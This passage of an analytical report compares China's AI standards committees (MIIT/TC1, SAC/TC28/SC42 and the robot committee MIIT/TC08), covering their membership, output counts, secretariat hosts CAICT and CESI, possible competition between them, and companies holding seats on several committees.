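| MIIT/TC08 (humanoid robots) | Xie Shaofeng, chief engineer of MIIT | Chinese Institute of Electronics | 76 | 40 (53%) |

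The last two company figures are counts of the employers in SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* and in its translated list for MIIT/TC08. Both counts exclude research institutes of CETC, a state-owned electronics group that has one institute on each committee. The SAC/TC28 count also excludes Beijing CESI Technology, which appears to be CESI's own company. If the CETC institute and Beijing CESI Technology were included, companies would make up 49% of SAC/TC28.

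If companies held a similar share of the seats on MIIT/TC1, they would have 19 to 22, which may or may not reach the 21 needed for a majority.

### The national AI subcommittee

According to SESEC, most Chinese work on AI standards before 2020 took place in SAC/TC28, in groups on subjects such as biometrics, voice interaction and big data. The national standards administration approved a separate AI subcommittee on 18 March 2020, according to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025). The subcommittee is numbered SC 42 after its international counterpart, the AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

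The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the subcommittee first met in August 2020, with 48 expert members and 173 member organisations. Lin Ning, a former Communist Party secretary of CESI, became chair, and Dong Jian became secretary-general. The vice-chairs included academics from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Members included Tencent, Huawei, iFlyTek, Alibaba's cloud unit and SenseTime, according to *SenseTime, Along with Huawei and Tencent, Joins the 'AI Committee'* (Zhu, 2020).

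By July 2025 the subcommittee had 62 expert members, 602 company members and 27 working groups, up from five at the start, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It added twelve of the groups in 2024, ten of them for particular industries. MIIT/TC1 attracted more member organisations in its first year but has far fewer working groups.

Reports differ widely on the output presented at the July 2025 plenary. The same SESEC report lists 83 national and 53 sector standards as published, while SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* lists 27 and 25, with many more in development.

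The lower figures are probably right. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes the 83 as national standards that the subcommittee and a coordinating group had "identified" by July, alongside 197 sector standards. The lower July account lists 25 sector standards as published, 127 in development and 45 under early study, which add up to 197. So the higher totals seem to include unfinished standards. The national figures don't match as well, since the same three stages add up to only 50, not 83.

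All these totals cover the whole country. The subcommittee's own working groups reported 43 published standards and 87 in development. The 43 probably include association and international standards, which several groups listed among their results.

The planned total had risen from 280 to 344 by December 2025, mostly through new national standards. In June 2026 the national standards administration counted over 40 national AI standards issued since the start of 2025, according to TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. MIIT/TC1 had issued 23 sector standards by April 2026, which is fewer, but not by much for a committee that began four years later.

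### Officials as chairs

SAC/TC28 started its fifth term on 29 May 2026 with an MIIT vice-minister as chair. The translated roster lists five vice-chairs: three from MIIT departments, one from the Central Military Commission and one from the agency that oversees the defence industry. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* names Liu Hongsheng of the national standards administration as a vice-chair. He is not on the roster, so it may not be the final version.

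MIIT administers SAC/TC28 and guides it jointly with the national standards administration, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). This gives the ministry a strong position in national standards as well as in its own.

The companies on SAC/TC28 are more varied than those known to be on MIIT/TC1. At least 20 of the 54 SAC/TC28 companies are state-owned, including the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Sinopec and State Grid, which mainly buy information technology. Two others, the Chinese subsidiaries of AMD and Microsoft, are foreign-owned. The armed forces hold 13 of SAC/TC28's 114 seats.

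SESEC says companies, all of them Chinese-owned, make up over 50% of MIIT/TC08. This majority depends on counting five humanoid robot innovation centres that are legally companies. Without them, companies hold 35 seats, or 46%. SESEC describes the two centres with vice-chairs as state-owned.

Two of the vice-chairs, Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AGIBOT, are founders of private robot makers. The committee has six working groups, including one for safety. At its first public event in February 2026, it named 52 standards to develop urgently.

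### Why CAICT and CESI host separate committees

CESI, which is also MIIT's Fourth Electronics Research Institute, hosts the national AI subcommittee because it already ran the secretariat of SAC/TC28. MIIT does not seem to have explained why it chose CAICT for its own AI committee. One likely reason is CAICT's background in telecommunications, where CCSA/TC602 was already working on AI.

The ministry also tends to spread secretariats among its institutes. When it proposed eleven more committees in February 2026, it chose CESI to host three and CAICT to host the one for the pharmaceutical industry, according to SESEC. Two other MIIT institutes were to host three between them.

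CESI is probably a vice-chair of CAICT's committee, MIIT/TC1. In its July 2025 slides on Chinese AI standards bodies, CESI says it is a "vice-chair unit" of the AI industry standardisation committee, which is almost certainly the same body. If so, CESI holds one of the seats whose holders the press reports did not identify, and at least one vice-chair comes from a research institute, as the ministry had planned.

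CAICT is not on the SAC/TC28 roster, although several other MIIT institutes are. It may have a seat on the AI subcommittee, whose current members are not public. CAICT also takes part in work below that level. According to SESEC, its experts joined CESI, Huawei and others in June 2026 to review national standards for grading the intelligence of phones, computers and other devices.

### Do the committees compete?

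After MIIT/TC1's plenary in December 2025, SESEC wrote that the committee might compete with the national subcommittee. In a later account of the robot committee, MIIT/TC08, SESEC wrote that MIIT/TC1 had created competition and that MIIT/TC08 would probably complicate it.

These are SESEC's inferences as an outside observer, and it does not describe any actual dispute. SESEC also credited the national subcommittee with over 80 standards to show how established it was. That figure probably comes from the July total that included unfinished work, so the gap between the two committees may be smaller than SESEC assumed.

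Officials speak of coordination between the committees. CESI promised to work closely with MIIT/TC08 after attending the committee's February event. CESI's Sun Chuanxing, a deputy secretary-general of MIIT/TC08, is also the main contact for the national subcommittee's group on embodied intelligence. In its proposal for a machine tool committee, MIIT wrote that the new body would complement the national committees without overlapping with them.

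The National AI Standardization General Group, a separate coordinating body formed in 2018, decides which committee handles which subject. CESI, one of the two possible competitors, also speaks for the group; its president presented the group's work report in July 2025.

In principle, the different ranks of standards also divide the committees' work. In its 2025 work plan, MIIT reserved recommended national standards mainly for common groundwork and for subjects that support mandatory standards, and left key technologies, processes, test methods, important products and typical applications to sector standards. The rule against duplicating recommended national standards also limits overlap.

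In practice the division is less clear. The national subcommittee's working groups also draft sector standards, usually with the electronics prefix SJ, while MIIT/TC1's known projects have the telecommunications prefix YD. The work overlaps in several areas:

- **Large models:** The national subcommittee has produced standards on requirements, testing and service maturity. MIIT/TC1 also treats the evaluation of large models as a priority.
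- **Risk management:** A national standard on assessing how well organisations manage AI risk came out in October 2025. Nine months later the ministry approved the sector standard on AI risk management that CAICT had helped to write. The two may differ enough to satisfy the rule against duplication, but both sort risks into levels.
- **Embodied intelligence:** Besides CAICT's EAI Bench, there is now a CESI benchmark called EIbench. MIIT/TC08 works on the same subject, and in May 2026 SAC/TC28 set up yet another working group for it.

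Many of the national subcommittee's newer projects are non-binding guidance documents (prefix GB/Z). According to SESEC, experts at the subcommittee's December 2025 meetings said that some might later become recommended or even mandatory national standards. The rule against duplication mentions only recommended national standards, so a guidance document may not prevent MIIT/TC1 from writing its own standard. But it does give the national subcommittee a head start if the document is later upgraded.

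CAICT and CESI probably have more reason to compete over testing than over anything else. CESI, much like CAICT, serves as a secretariat, drafts standards and tests models. It has evaluated large models for ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, with its own benchmark, LMBench, and used the results to draw up a "whitelist" to help state-owned companies choose a model. For a developer, a place on such a list could matter more than whether the underlying standard is national or sector.

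MIIT can limit this competition because it oversees both institutes and one of its vice-ministers chairs SAC/TC28. It also promotes the national committee's work. The Beijing News reported that in June 2026 MIIT official Fan Bin presented seven national standards on how AI agents connect with each other, which more than 70 companies, universities and institutes had helped draft. The two institutes will probably keep competing for projects and test customers, but the ministry has little reason to let them produce contradictory standards.

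### Companies with seats on several committees

Ten of the 13 companies known to have seats on MIIT/TC1 also have a seat on SAC/TC28 or MIIT/TC08:

| Also on | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlyTek, China Mobile |
| SAC/TC28 only | Alibaba, Tencent, Ant Group, China Unicom |
| MIIT/TC08 only | Unitree |
| Neither | Moore Threads, China Telecom, Changan Automobile |

The table counts subsidiaries together with their parent companies. A company in the last row can still take part without a seat. In June 2026, for example, Moore Threads joined a SAC/TC28 working group's meeting on connections between computing chips.

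You Fang, the Huawei standards director who joined MIIT/TC1 in 2024, is also on the rosters of the other two committees. If You Fang is still on MIIT/TC1, he or she has reached the limit of two MIIT committees, since SAC/TC28 does not count towards that limit. Baidu has a different person on each committee, which gives it more specialised knowledge but requires more coordination inside the company.

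CAICT also shares people between committees. Wei Kai, the secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, is an ordinary member of MIIT/TC08.

Companies with seats on more than one committee can take a proposal to whichever is more receptive. They can also warn one committee when another is working on the same subject, and have good reason to, since they would have to follow both standards. In April 2026 Huawei, Alibaba, iFlyTek, SenseTime and Ant Group joined CAICT at a CESI meeting on international AI standards, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Smaller companies that can spare only one expert have fewer such opportunities.

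### Later ministry committees

MIIT has since used much the same structure in other industries. Each of its eleven proposals from early 2026 names a secretariat host and a scope for sector standards. SESEC dates the call for comments to 13 February, but gives January in a later article.

One of the eleven, the industrial software committee, held its founding meeting in Hangzhou in October 2026, according to Xinhua. MIIT's Fifth Electronics Research Institute hosts the committee's secretariat. At their first session, the members approved a charter, secretariat rules and a drafting procedure, as MIIT/TC1's members had done. The ministry may have copied these documents from MIIT/TC1, or its general rules may require every committee to adopt them.
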